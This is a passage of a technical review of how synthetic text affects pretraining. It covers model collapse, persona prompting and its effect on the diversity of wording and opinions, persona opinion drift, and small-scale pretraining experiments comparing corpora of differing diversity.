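Shumailov and colleagues describe the data for each new generation as a mixture α·p_new + β·p_previous + γ·p_original, where α, β and γ add up to 1. Their proofs set β and γ to zero, so each model learns only from the newest output. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) confirmed these zero values when it fixed a misprint.

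In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this arrangement with one in which data accumulate. They pretrained small models from scratch on TinyStories and had each one write a new dataset of the same size. The next model learned either from the new dataset alone or from all the data so far. The table gives the average loss on held-out stories for a model with 9 million parameters. Lower loss means better prediction.

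| Training data | Temperature | 1st model | 4th model | 10th model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest output only | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Newest output only | 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Newest output only, in growing amounts | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |
| Original stories and all output so far | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |
| Original stories and all output so far | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | not reported |

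Keeping the original stories prevented the decline, even at a low temperature. Discarding them but increasing the amount of new text still left some decline, so dataset size does not explain the whole difference. However, OpenAI's models had written the "original" stories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping an original dataset, not of keeping human writing.

The same researchers explain the result with linear regression, a method that fits a straight-line relation to data. The first model's squared error is c = σ²d/(n − d − 1), where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of inputs and n the number of examples in each round. If new data replace the old, the error after g rounds is c × g. If data accumulate, it is c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²), which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation. Accumulation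 helps because the data from round g make up only 1/g of the total, so their noise adds only c/g² to the error.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends this to a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. It proves that a model can stay close to the original distribution even as the share of real data approaches zero. With n examples per round, the model's parameters stay, with high probability, within a distance proportional to 1/√n of the true ones. This bound does not grow with the number of rounds, although n has to increase slightly as rounds are added.

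The proof requires smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters changes the model's output only slightly. Barzilai and Shamir also construct an example without smoothness, in which training can collapse in the second round even though the training set still contains all the real data. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first model fits them almost perfectly but gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. If one value from that range enters the generated data, the second model fits an extremely narrow spike to it and gives the spike far too much weight. The researchers call their examples artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy the smoothness conditions, at least approximately. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026) likewise treats accumulation as a safeguard that depends on such conditions.

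Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because it had stopped rising. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model's error with that of one trained on the same amount of natural data, which is a stricter test than whether the error stays below some limit. Accumulating synthetic data can fail this stricter test. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which it left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

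### Sharpening with human text in the mix

The proofs about accumulation do not cover sharpening, because they assume that each model's output is a faithful sample of what it has learned. The table shows the effect of sharpening in the library example, where support for fines starts at 70 per cent and every model writes at a temperature of 0.5. Each figure is the share of support that a model learns from its training data.

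| Training data | 1st model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest output only | 70% | 84% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% human text, 40% newest output | 70% | 76% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| Human text plus an equal batch from every earlier model | 70% | 77% | 82% | 85% | 93% |

A fixed share of human text stops the decline, and opposition settles at about 20 per cent. Accumulation only slows the decline, because by the tenth model human text makes up just a tenth of the data. Average loss would barely change, since only a few words in a long document indicate its position on fines.

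Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar with images of faces. When data accumulated, the generated faces still differed in main features such as gender, but details such as glasses largely disappeared. The model could still reconstruct glasses from a photograph of someone wearing them, so it was still able to produce them but rarely did when generating new faces.

Biased data can also cancel the benefit of a larger corpus. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Barzilai and Shamir point out that this result concerns a single round of training on data drawn partly from a source that differs from the real one. More text reduces random error but not the bias from a source that consistently favours fines.

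Verification is another possible remedy. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even a little feedback from the truth substantially reduced the risk of collapse. This works well for maths problems, because a program can check the answers and discard wrong ones. But a question such as whether libraries should fine late readers has no agreed answer to check against. A developer could compare the share of texts on each side with survey results and generate more for whichever side is underrepresented, but a filter that keeps only the "best" arguments may narrow the corpus further.

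### Which assumptions match pretraining

Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection to predictions of catastrophe is that they assume complete replacement, which is unrealistic because developers do not delete human text after each model. They also argue that chance would take a very long time to remove all variety from a corpus of realistic size. In a simple model where documents fall into fixed categories, the expected number of rounds before only one category remains is proportional to the number of documents times the entropy, or spread, of the original distribution. On that basis, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

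*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) also considers a mixture of real and generated data the more realistic case for future models. The proportions can change considerably during training, though, and Solar Open received most of its synthetic text late. Developers also select from the accumulated text instead of using all of it, and their quality filters make the selection far from random. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error appears to stabilise when models train on a random selection of a fixed size, but by 2025 nobody had proved this.

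The assumption of faithful sampling fits practice poorly. Most generators are post-trained assistants, which already favour some answers over others, and developers may also lower the temperature and filter the results. The chain from one model to the next is usually short and often crosses between companies, as when NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3 to rewrite web pages. Results about infinitely many rounds are therefore of limited use, but one round of sharpening can reduce a 30 per cent minority to 16 per cent.

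Schaeffer and colleagues expect that the average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit, but that models will lose some rare content. They consider it unclear how much will be lost and how fast. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that the loss may affect marginalised communities and speakers of languages with little written material earlier and more severely, because their writing is already rare in the data.

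### When personas add variety

Developers can use personas to counter sharpening when generating the text. If a share w_k of the prompts uses persona k, the corpus follows the mixture p(x) = Σ w_k p(x|k), where p(x|k) is the probability that the generator writes text x as persona k.

Entropy measures the spread of this mixture in bits. For a yes/no question with a probability p of "yes", it is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Unanimous answers have an entropy of 0, and an even split has an entropy of 1 bit. For answers X from personas K, the total spread has two parts:

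H(X) = H(X|K) + I(X;K)

H(X|K) is the average spread of the generator's answers within a single persona. The mutual information I(X;K) is the spread that comes from differences between personas. It also measures how much an answer reveals about which persona gave it.

Suppose a developer uses two personas equally often and asks whether libraries should charge fines. The table compares a pair of personas who mostly agree and a pair who do not.

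| | Similar personas | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" from each persona | 95% and 85% | 90% and 30% |
| "Yes" overall | 90% | 60% |
| Total spread, in bits | 0.469 | 0.971 |
| Average spread within a persona | 0.448 | 0.675 |
| Contribution of the personas | 0.021 | 0.296 |
| "Yes" overall at a temperature of 0.5 | 98% | 57% |

The similar personas contribute about 0.02 bits and the different ones about 0.30. If the generator already answered "yes" 90 per cent of the time without a persona, the similar pair would not widen its answers, because the total would stay at 0.469 bits. A million personas that each produced "yes" 90 per cent of the time would contribute nothing. Persona descriptions widen the values in a corpus only as far as the generator's answers depend on those descriptions.

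The temperature row shows how personas can preserve a minority answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the different personas move from 90 and 30 per cent "yes" to about 99 and 16 per cent. Each becomes more one-sided, but the overall split only moves from 60/40 to 57/43. Without personas, the same temperature would turn a 60/40 split into 69/31. The similar personas both lean towards "yes", so the lower temperature reduces their combined share of "no" answers from 10 per cent to less than 2.

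The mutual information between X and the persona depends on what X stands for. The retired librarian, the student and the accountant all supported fines in their first texts, but their writing was different enough for a reader to tell them apart. Suppose each persona appears equally often and a reader can always identify the writer. The mutual information is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if X is the whole text. It is zero if X is only the position on fines, because all three agree.

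The same formula applies to rephrasing, with K as the source document instead of a persona. If half the source pages oppose fines and their rewrites still do, the new corpus keeps the disagreement. But if the generator turns every page into a neutral explanation of how fines work, the new corpus loses the disagreement, even if it covers all the same libraries.

In practice, personas may recover only part of the spread found among people. When answers to the Korean survey question about environmental priorities were classed only by whether they were the first option, the spread among the people surveyed was 0.90 bits. The spread of the model's answers rose from 0 bits without a persona to 0.47 with a full one, so differences between personas contributed at most 0.47 bits.

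Mutual information does not measure realism either. When personas reverse a real difference between two groups, as they often did in that study, the reversed difference adds as much to I(X;K) as a correct one of the same size.

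## Measurements of generated text: wording, ideas and opinions

Researchers can measure how much personas change the wording, ideas and opinions in generated text. Wording is the easiest to measure because a program can count repeated phrases in millions of documents. Ideas and opinions take more work because a person or a model must first identify what each text claims.

### Four measures of wording

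Four measures are common:

- The compression ratio is the size of a corpus divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. These programs store a repeated string once and refer back to it, so repetitive text shrinks more. A megabyte of text that shrinks to 400 kilobytes has a ratio of 2.5, and one that shrinks to 200 kilobytes has a ratio of 5. A higher ratio means less variety.
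- N-gram diversity is based on n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, researchers divide the number of different sequences by the total number, then add the four results. The maximum is 4, for a text that never repeats a word.
- Self-repetition reflects how many of a document's four-word sequences also occur in other documents. It picks up stock phrases such as "it is important to".
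- Embedding similarity is meant to compare meaning. A model turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the similarity is a·b / (|a| |b|), and the score for a corpus is the average over all pairs.

The table shows n-gram diversity for two pairs of sentences about the high street. Both pairs include "I would vote to close the street to cars". The other sentence is "I would vote to open the street to cars" in the opposing pair and "Ban traffic from our town centre" in the agreeing pair.

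| Length of sequence | Opposing pair: different / total | Agreeing pair: different / total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 / 18 | 14 / 15 |
| 2 words | 10 / 16 | 13 / 13 |
| 3 words | 10 / 14 | 11 / 11 |
| 4 words | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 |
| N-gram diversity | 2.67 | 3.93 |

The sentences that agree look much more varied than the ones that disagree. Embedding similarity only partly solves this problem, because texts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when they take opposite sides.

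Text length also affects diversity scores. A long text repeats common words such as "the" and "of" more often than a short one, so its n-gram diversity is usually lower. If a persona makes a generator write shorter answers, the corpus may look more varied for that reason alone.

### What personas add to wording

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, applied a set of such measures to the prompts and responses in persona-driven data. Even with personas, the synthetic prompts were significantly less diverse than prompts that people had written.

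They then had models of different sizes write responses without a persona, with a coarse persona such as "a chemist", and with a fine-grained one such as "a chemist who tests drinking water for a rural county". Personas made the wording of the responses more diverse, particularly in larger models. But the extra detail in the fine-grained personas brought minimal gains compared with stating a length limit in the prompt.

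Each score covers responses to 100 different prompts, so much of the variety it measures comes from the prompts. A story about a lighthouse and one about a divorce share few phrases, whoever writes them. The scores do not show how much the responses of a hundred personas to a single prompt would differ, which a developer needs to know before using personas to generate many texts from a short list of topics.

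The kind of detail seems to matter more than the amount. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) used six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write 118,098 search queries for the car advertising website Autotrader UK. Each model received a list of criteria, such as a make and a maximum price, and wrote what a shopper might type. The researchers tested nine versions of the prompt with the same criteria in each, so the subject could not explain differences between versions.

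Some versions of the prompt gave the shopper a Big Five personality, and one gave demographic details. Others specified a kind of adjective or a grammatical form. For a Ford under £8,000, a prompt requiring a question might produce "Which Fords can I get for less than £8,000?", and one requiring a noun phrase might produce "Ford under £8,000".

Personality and adjectives, alone or together, barely changed the wording. The share of distinct two-word sequences stayed within 0.003 of the figure for a plain prompt. Demographic details increased variety slightly. The four versions that prescribed a grammatical form were the most varied, but the effect depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced much more varied queries, three other models stayed close to their usual phrasing, and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models became more repetitive.

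The more varied queries were also less reliable. The researchers trained small models to turn queries back into search criteria, then had a panel of language models check the synthetic queries that all the small models got wrong. The panel judged that 38 to 42 per cent of those from the grammar prompts did not match the original criteria, compared with 28 per cent of those from personality prompts alone. The most common fault was a missing condition, as when "Ford under £8,000" becomes "Ford £8,000".

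Real queries were much shorter than the synthetic ones. Visitors to the site typed 4.8 words on average, while the synthetic queries averaged 17.6. Queries of one or two words made up 47.3 per cent of real traffic but only 0.9 per cent of the synthetic corpus. A corpus can therefore have varied phrasing and still contain very few of the short queries that make up nearly half of real traffic.

In *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026), giving personas different levels of elaborateness raised the standard deviation of utterance length from 7.0 to 18.2 in simulated interviews about travel. Assigning personality traits seems to have added little, possibly because the generated personas already differed in personality.

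The results for PersonaFactory's separate style entries fit this pattern. Describing how a person writes probably does more to vary a corpus's wording than adding facts about who that person is.

### What rewriting removes

Rephrased corpora start with the variety of real authors' writing, and the generator may remove some of it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish and rewrite human texts. One experiment used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before the release of ChatGPT. They scored each text's writing complexity and compared how widely the scores varied before and after the models rewrote the texts.

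When language models rewrote texts, the variance of writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent, depending on the dataset and the model. This is a fall of about 11 to 29 per cent in standard deviation. The rewritten texts kept their subject, and 87 per cent had an embedding similarity to the original above 0.95. The models rewrote only thousands of the project's more than 880,000 texts, most of which belong to a separate study of how writing has changed over time.

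Computer models were also less accurate at identifying authors' personal characteristics after the rewriting, by an average of six percentage points, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study. Some links between words and traits weakened, such as those between pronouns and extraversion and between words about friends and loyalty, while others remained, such as the link between religious words and a concern for purity. Loyalty and purity are moral values, so rewriting can remove some evidence of what an author cares about while keeping the topic and much of the vocabulary.

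These figures are more likely to be too low than too high for rephrased corpora. The prompts in the experiment asked for small improvements, for example in clarity or grammar, whereas a rephrasing pipeline may ask for a textbook passage or a list of facts. To turn an angry forum post into a textbook passage, a model has to remove more of the author's wording and views than it would to correct the grammar. However, the three models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may preserve more when a developer asks them to.

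Using several formats can hide the loss of variety. Suppose the original pages have a variance in complexity of 100, and a developer rewrites equal shares of them in four formats. Within each format, the variance falls to 50. The formats have average complexities of 40, 50, 50 and 60, and the variance of these averages is (10² + 0² + 0² + 10²) / 4 = 50. Adding the two variances gives a total of 100, the same as before. A developer who monitored only the total would see no change, although half of the variance now comes from the prompts instead of the authors.

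This matters for corpus personas because, if a model learns to imitate authors by inferring what kind of person wrote a text, it needs clues that connect style with values. A rewritten corpus may contain as many styles as before but have weaker connections between those styles and the kinds of people who wrote the original texts.

Recent web pages may have lost some variety before any developer rewrites them. Sourati and colleagues also analysed 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. The variance of writing complexity declined in all three after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The evidence that AI caused the decline is mixed. The decline had begun earlier in the abstracts, and the amount of machine-written text in the news articles did not predict later changes in variance.

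### Personas and the range of ideas

Two texts can share most of their vocabulary but contain different ideas. One test for the range of ideas is the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. In one example from *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), a model suggested a broader range of uses for a tin can with personas than without. A gardener persona might propose a pot for seedlings, and a musician persona a shaker filled with rice.

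The paper also describes two methods for selecting personas from a large pool, both based on the distances between personas. One selects a set that leaves as many candidates as possible close to a selected persona. The other makes the smallest distance between any two selected personas as large as possible. The first method covers the populated regions of the pool, and the second favours unusual characters at its edges. Across three creativity tests, diversifying the personas could improve responses, in comparisons that included random personas and no persona.

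The uses a model suggests for a tin can reveal little about values, though, and its stories may not reveal much more. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) combines five personality traits, each with two settings, into 32 profiles. Under its instructions for stories, the profile should influence features such as tone, imagery, pacing and emotional framing. A model could follow these instructions fully and still write 32 stories with the same moral.

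### Many personas on one question

The best evidence on how much different personas' answers to the same question diverge comes from *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026). Yao took 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, on subjects such as AI ethics, religion and gender politics. Seven models from seven companies answered each question 20 times in each of five conditions. In one condition, the models had no persona. In the other four, they answered once as each of 20 people, whose descriptions became more detailed from one condition to the next.

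| Description in the prompt | Effect on the spread of opinions |
|---|---|
| None | Starting point |
| One sentence naming an occupation | Largest gain, in all seven models |
| Also name, age, race, gender and location | No consistent gain, and a loss in three models |
| Also education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning | Almost no change |
| Also a life story of about 150 words, with values and concerns | Some further gain in all seven models |

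Yao had another model extract every opinion from the answers, so that differences in style would not affect the results. An opinion was any statement that others could agree or disagree with, and the model discarded facts, practical advice and remarks about the persona. Yao then turned each opinion into an embedding and calculated the average distance between the embeddings.

Naming an occupation consistently increased the spread. To measure this consistency, Yao subtracts the number of questions on which the spread shrank from the number on which it grew, then divides by the total. The result was at least 0.62 for every model. If there were no ties, a score of 0.62 would mean that the spread grew on 81 of 100 questions and shrank on 19. The models expressed fewer opinions with personas, about 204 per question with the full life story compared with 338 without a persona. But in samples of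 equal size, the opinions expressed with personas fell into 13 to 61 per cent more categories.

Telling the models to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect on the narrowness of their output, as did raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the models' probabilities unchanged, so much of the narrowness seems to come from the probabilities themselves.

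Changing the form of the conversation worked better. Yao also asked personas neutral follow-up questions and had them hold discussions in groups of five. The resulting opinions overlapped little with those from single answers, so combining formats covered more opinions than any one format did.

Yao's measure still does not show whether the personas disagree. "Fines keep books in circulation" and "Fines teach children to be responsible" are distinct opinions, but both support fines. Twenty personas could therefore score well by giving twenty reasons for the same conclusion. "Fines are fair" and "Fines are unfair" disagree but probably have similar embeddings. Yao acknowledges that simulating a population faithfully requires a broad range of opinions, but that such a range does not guarantee a faithful simulation.

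### Opinion drift in model-written personas

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, looked at which positions personas take. They produced about a million personas of Americans with six open models, at four levels:

1. Census personas have only an age, sex, race and state, which the researchers drew from official data without a language model.
2. For objective personas, a model adds facts such as income, education and occupation, using fixed categories.
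3. For subjective personas, the model also fills in attributes such as political affiliation and leisure preferences in its own words.
4. For descriptive personas, the model receives the census details and writes a free account of the person.

A model then played each persona and voted in a simulated US presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B was used both to write and to play the personas, the census personas came closest to the actual 2024 result. The more a model had written about the personas, the further left the vote moved, until the Democratic candidate won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same drift, even though the real results were presumably in the training data. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another played them.

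Li and colleagues score each simulation as 1 − W, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real results. For a choice between two candidates, W is the difference between a candidate's simulated and real vote shares. If 70 per cent of personas vote for a candidate who received 50 per cent of the real vote, W is 0.2 and the score is 0.8.

The drift also appeared in questions that weren't about elections. Personas with more model-written detail more often chose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, valued a degree in the humanities over one in science or engineering, and preferred the film *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to these questions, so they could show how the answers changed but not which personas were more realistic.

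The way models write about people may be part of the explanation. The descriptions became more positive and more subjective as the models added detail. Asked to describe a 58-year-old man from Wyoming, a model might write that he volunteers at the library, loves the mountains and believes in listening to others. These details are plausible, but a model asked to vote as this man may take him for a liberal. If most descriptions lean the same way, the simulated electorate becomes more liberal.

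More detail did little harm in Yao's results, and the difference from Li and colleagues' findings may be due to how the personas' political leanings were set. Yao's personas had a fixed leaning, which the prompt stated from the fourth condition onwards, whereas Li and colleagues left the leaning to the model. A model that invents the details may carry its preferences into every description, so specifying a persona's opinions may preserve variety.

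Nemotron-Personas could have this problem, because the free text that a language model adds to each record may imply political opinions that are not recorded in any field. Li and colleagues did not test NVIDIA's personas, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the size of any drift in current collections is unknown.

A shift in the average answer can also reduce disagreement. If real people split evenly on a question and personas split 80 to 20, the entropy of the answers falls from 1 bit to 0.72. A state-by-state map of winners does not show how much disagreement remains, because a candidate can win every state with 55 per cent of the vote or with 95.

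### Caricature and flattened groups

Even when a simulated group's average opinion is right, its members can sound too much alike or too much like a stereotype. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call a simulation of a persona a caricature when its text both is distinguishable from what the model writes without the persona and exaggerates the persona's defining features at the expense of the topic. A simulated retired bus driver who brings up buses when asked about school meals would be an example.

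Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced caricatures most often when simulating political and marginalised groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how often current generators do this. Caricature can also inflate measures of variety, because exaggeration makes personas easier to tell apart and so raises the mutual information between text and persona. A corpus of caricatures can therefore score as more diverse than a corpus of believable people.

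*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to portray a group as outsiders imagine it and to make its members too similar. Either fault can occur without the other, since a model could describe the average blind person accurately but make all blind people alike, or give them varied opinions that blind people rarely hold.

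This flattening is especially likely to affect people whose views do not match their group. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested personas whose combinations of traits are uncommon in survey data, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Models were 9.7 per cent less steerable towards these personas than towards those with expected combinations, and sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead of the one in the prompt. Models trained on human feedback were easier to steer overall but gave less diverse views for each persona.

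This weakens the simplest remedy for opinions missing from a synthetic corpus, which is to write them into the persona descriptions. A model may easily simulate an accountant who opposes library fines, but a strict former judge who opposes them may drift towards supporting them because the rest of his description suggests that he would. Persona collections that draw traits independently contain many such conflicting combinations, and the generator may remove some of them when it writes the text.

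The personas in the 2026 Korean survey comparison often reversed real differences between groups, rather than exaggerating them as a caricature would. The newer and older results share only the finding that demographic details are a poor guide to what people think.

### When personas do reproduce human variation

Personas work best when real people supply the detail. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model then took the role of each participant and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes. It reproduced the participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later. For example, if participants gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time, the model would match them 68 per cent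 of the time.

That is much stronger evidence than a plausible spread of answers, because it compares each persona with a particular person. Li and colleagues also accept that extensive human data can make simulations more faithful. But in a two-hour interview, someone explains their life and opinions in thousands of words, far more than a typical persona description contains. The experiment therefore shows that a model can express human variety when its prompt contains that variety, but not that the model can supply it.

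Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, conclude that earlier problems with simulated personality gradually disappear as model-written profiles improve. They started from census data, had a model add life experiences, interests and behaviour, and gave the resulting personas a Big Five personality test. As the profiles became more detailed and realistic, the way the personas' personality changed with age moved closer to the pattern in surveys of real people. Bai and colleagues still describe today's simulated personalities as far from human ones.

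Their result and the drift that Li and colleagues found can both be true, because a curve of personality against age shows averages. If real 30-year-olds score anywhere from 20 to 80 on a trait and simulated ones all score between 45 and 55, both groups can have an average of 50 and fit the same curve. Personality is also different from opinion, since two equally agreeable people can vote for opposing parties.

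### What researchers mean by "diversity"

Researchers who build synthetic datasets rarely define diversity in terms of values. In *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (2025), Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues started with 756 papers that mentioned synthetic data and analysed the 52 that explained how to generate synthetic text. These 52 came from five leading conferences on artificial intelligence and computational linguistics. Twenty-five of them used the word "diverse" or "diversity", and eight of those 25 addressed problems that affect non-dominant groups, such as a lack of tools for a particular language.

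Most of the papers treated diversity as variation in a general technical problem. Researchers might generate text in an underserved language, for example, without asking what its speakers needed. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found only one paper that started from the needs of particular users. It dealt with search queries on shopping websites and aimed to help people in regions with low English proficiency, who often misspelled their searches.

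The conference papers extend only to early 2024, before persona-driven generation became common, so newer work may define the term differently. The measures themselves give some reason for doubt. The table shows what would happen to each measure if a developer took a corpus of 1,000 texts in favour of library fines and changed half of them to oppose fines, altering as few words as possible.

| Measure | What it compares | Effect of the change |
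|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio, n-gram diversity, self-repetition | Words and phrases | Very small |
| Variance of writing complexity | How complex the prose is | Almost none |
| Embedding similarity | Subject and general meaning | Probably small |
| Yao's distance between opinions | Separate claims | Uncertain, because opposite claims can have similar embeddings |
| Li and colleagues' alignment score | Share of personas choosing each answer | Large, if the personas' answers change with the texts |

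Two newer measures of diversity could detect a range of values, but only if they took account of the position each text supports when comparing or grouping texts. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DCScore, which treats diversity as a classification problem and, roughly, gives higher scores to texts that are easy to tell apart. The LLM cluster score has a language model sort texts into groups.

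Of the measures in the table, only the alignment score directly concerns positions on disputed questions. It is higher when answers match those of a real population, so a developer who deliberately overrepresented rare views would score worse. It also relies on multiple-choice answers, while a pretraining corpus consists mostly of prose. Liu and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests did not predict how well a model would express a persona's views in free text. A developer who wants to know which values a corpus contains therefore has to classify its documents by the positions they express.

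## Pretraining experiments that vary the diversity of synthetic text

To find out whether a more varied corpus produces a better or more varied model, researchers have to pretrain several models that differ only in their synthetic text. This is expensive, so the published experiments mostly use models with around a billion parameters or fewer. Researchers judge these models mainly by their accuracy on questions that have correct answers.

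### An early controlled test

Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, used GPT-4 to extract topics and keywords from Wikipedia pages, and had 620,000 topics after removing duplicates. They then generated texts about these topics, usually with GPT-4o, and mixed them with 34 billion tokens of real web pages, code and mathematics. They pretrained a 350-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 150 billion.

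They then fine-tuned the models on instructions with answers. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on eight sets of questions about common sense and language understanding, and averaged the results.

The usual measures of diversity, such as n-gram diversity and compression, barely distinguished some of the corpora and often ranked them in different orders. The researchers therefore devised the LLM cluster score, which has four steps:

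1. Show a language model five random texts from the corpus and ask which features would help to sort them. Repeat this 100 times and keep the most frequent features.
2. Draw ten texts at random and have the model sort them into clusters by these features, with a reason for each cluster.
3. Have the model check the clusters and discard any that make no sense.
4. Divide the number of clusters by the number of texts per cluster. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 5,000 random draws and average the results.

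As a formula, D = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ/Sᵢ, where N is the number of draws, Cᵢ the number of clusters in draw i and Sᵢ the number of texts per cluster. Suppose a model sorts ten texts about libraries like this:

| Cluster | Texts |
|---|---|
| Textbook passages on how libraries set fines | 3 |
| Blog posts on borrowing habits | 2 |
| How-to guides to renewing a book | 2 |
| Academic passages on the history of lending | 2 |
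| A children's story about a lost book | 1 |

This draw has five clusters with an average of two texts each, so it scores 5/2 = 2.5. Ten texts in a single cluster would score 0.1, and ten texts in ten separate clusters would score 10. If every text is in exactly one cluster, S is 10/C and the score is C²/10, so a sixth cluster would raise the score from 2.5 to 3.6. The researchers report scores of about 4 when they test the method's settings, which corresponds to roughly six clusters in ten texts.

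One published value does not fit this reading. The average score for draws of five texts was 5.12, but five texts in five clusters would score only 5, so the actual calculation may differ from the formula in some detail.

With the settings above, the leading features included subject, density of concepts and technical terms, and narrative structure. None of these concerns the position a text takes, so the ten texts about libraries would probably score 2.5 whether all of them supported fines or half opposed them.

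### More topics, styles and personas

Chen and colleagues first varied the number of topics and how many textbook passages GPT-4o wrote on each. The table gives the larger model's average accuracy as a percentage.

| Passages per topic | 100,000 topics | 300,000 topics | 100,000 topics, fine-tuned | 300,000 topics, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.86 | 55.30 | 57.57 | 58.03 |
| 20 | 55.02 | 55.81 | 58.19 | 58.65 |
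| 30 | 55.06 | 55.24 | 58.20 | 58.16 |

More topics usually helped. With 300,000 topics, accuracy fell when passages per topic rose from 20 to 30, and the smaller model showed the same pattern. The cluster score also rose and then fell, which suggests that GPT-4o was repeating itself.

However, the number of topics is hard to separate from the amount of text. The researchers repeated the smaller corpora until each supplied 4.5 billion tokens, which took nearly eight copies of the smallest corpus but only one of the largest. The fairest comparison is between two corpora of similar size, one with 100,000 topics and 30 passages per topic (1.48 billion tokens) and the other with 300,000 topics and 10 passages per topic (1.74 billion). Extra topics made little difference in this comparison. The larger model scored 55.06 with the first corpus and 55.30 with the second before fine-tuning, and 58.20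 and 58.03 after.

The next experiment varied the prompt. The researchers started with a topic alone, then added four styles: two kinds of textbook, blog posts and how-to articles. Next they added personas from Persona Hub, and finally they let GPT-4o combine several topics in one text. Each prompt produced 10 to 13 billion tokens, which they repeated to reach 20 billion. They also trained models on the two versions of Cosmopedia, cut to the same size.

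| Synthetic text | 350M | 350M, fine-tuned | 1.4B | 1.4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.94 | 50.00 | 54.76 | 57.16 |
| Cosmopedia, first version | 51.61 | 52.64 | 56.25 | 59.46 |
| Cosmopedia, second version | 51.59 | 53.29 | 55.84 | 59.46 |
| Topic | 51.40 | 53.03 | 56.15 | 59.88 |
| Topic and style | 51.81 | 53.37 | 56.74 | 60.97 |
| Topic, style and persona | 51.92 | 54.29 | 57.82 | 61.32 |
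| Several topics, style and persona | 51.74 | 54.06 | 56.99 | 60.59 |

Adding personas raised average accuracy in all four columns, by 0.11, 0.92, 1.08 and 0.35 points. The consistent direction is more persuasive than any one figure, because the tables give no error ranges and the smallest gain could easily be chance. COPA, one of the eight tests, has only whole-percentage scores here, and a one-point change on it moves the average by 0.125 points.

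The researchers never added personas without also varying the style, so the experiment shows only what personas add to a corpus that already varies in topic and style. GPT-4o also used the personas only as audiences, choosing the most suitable one for each text from a random set. A text might explain tides to a fisherman without expressing the fisherman's opinions. Nothing in this procedure gives one author the same values across several documents, so it creates no corpus personas.

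The last row of the table suggests that giving the generator more freedom can reduce variety. When GPT-4o could choose which topics to combine, both the cluster score and the accuracy fell. The researchers think the flexible combinations introduced more repetition.

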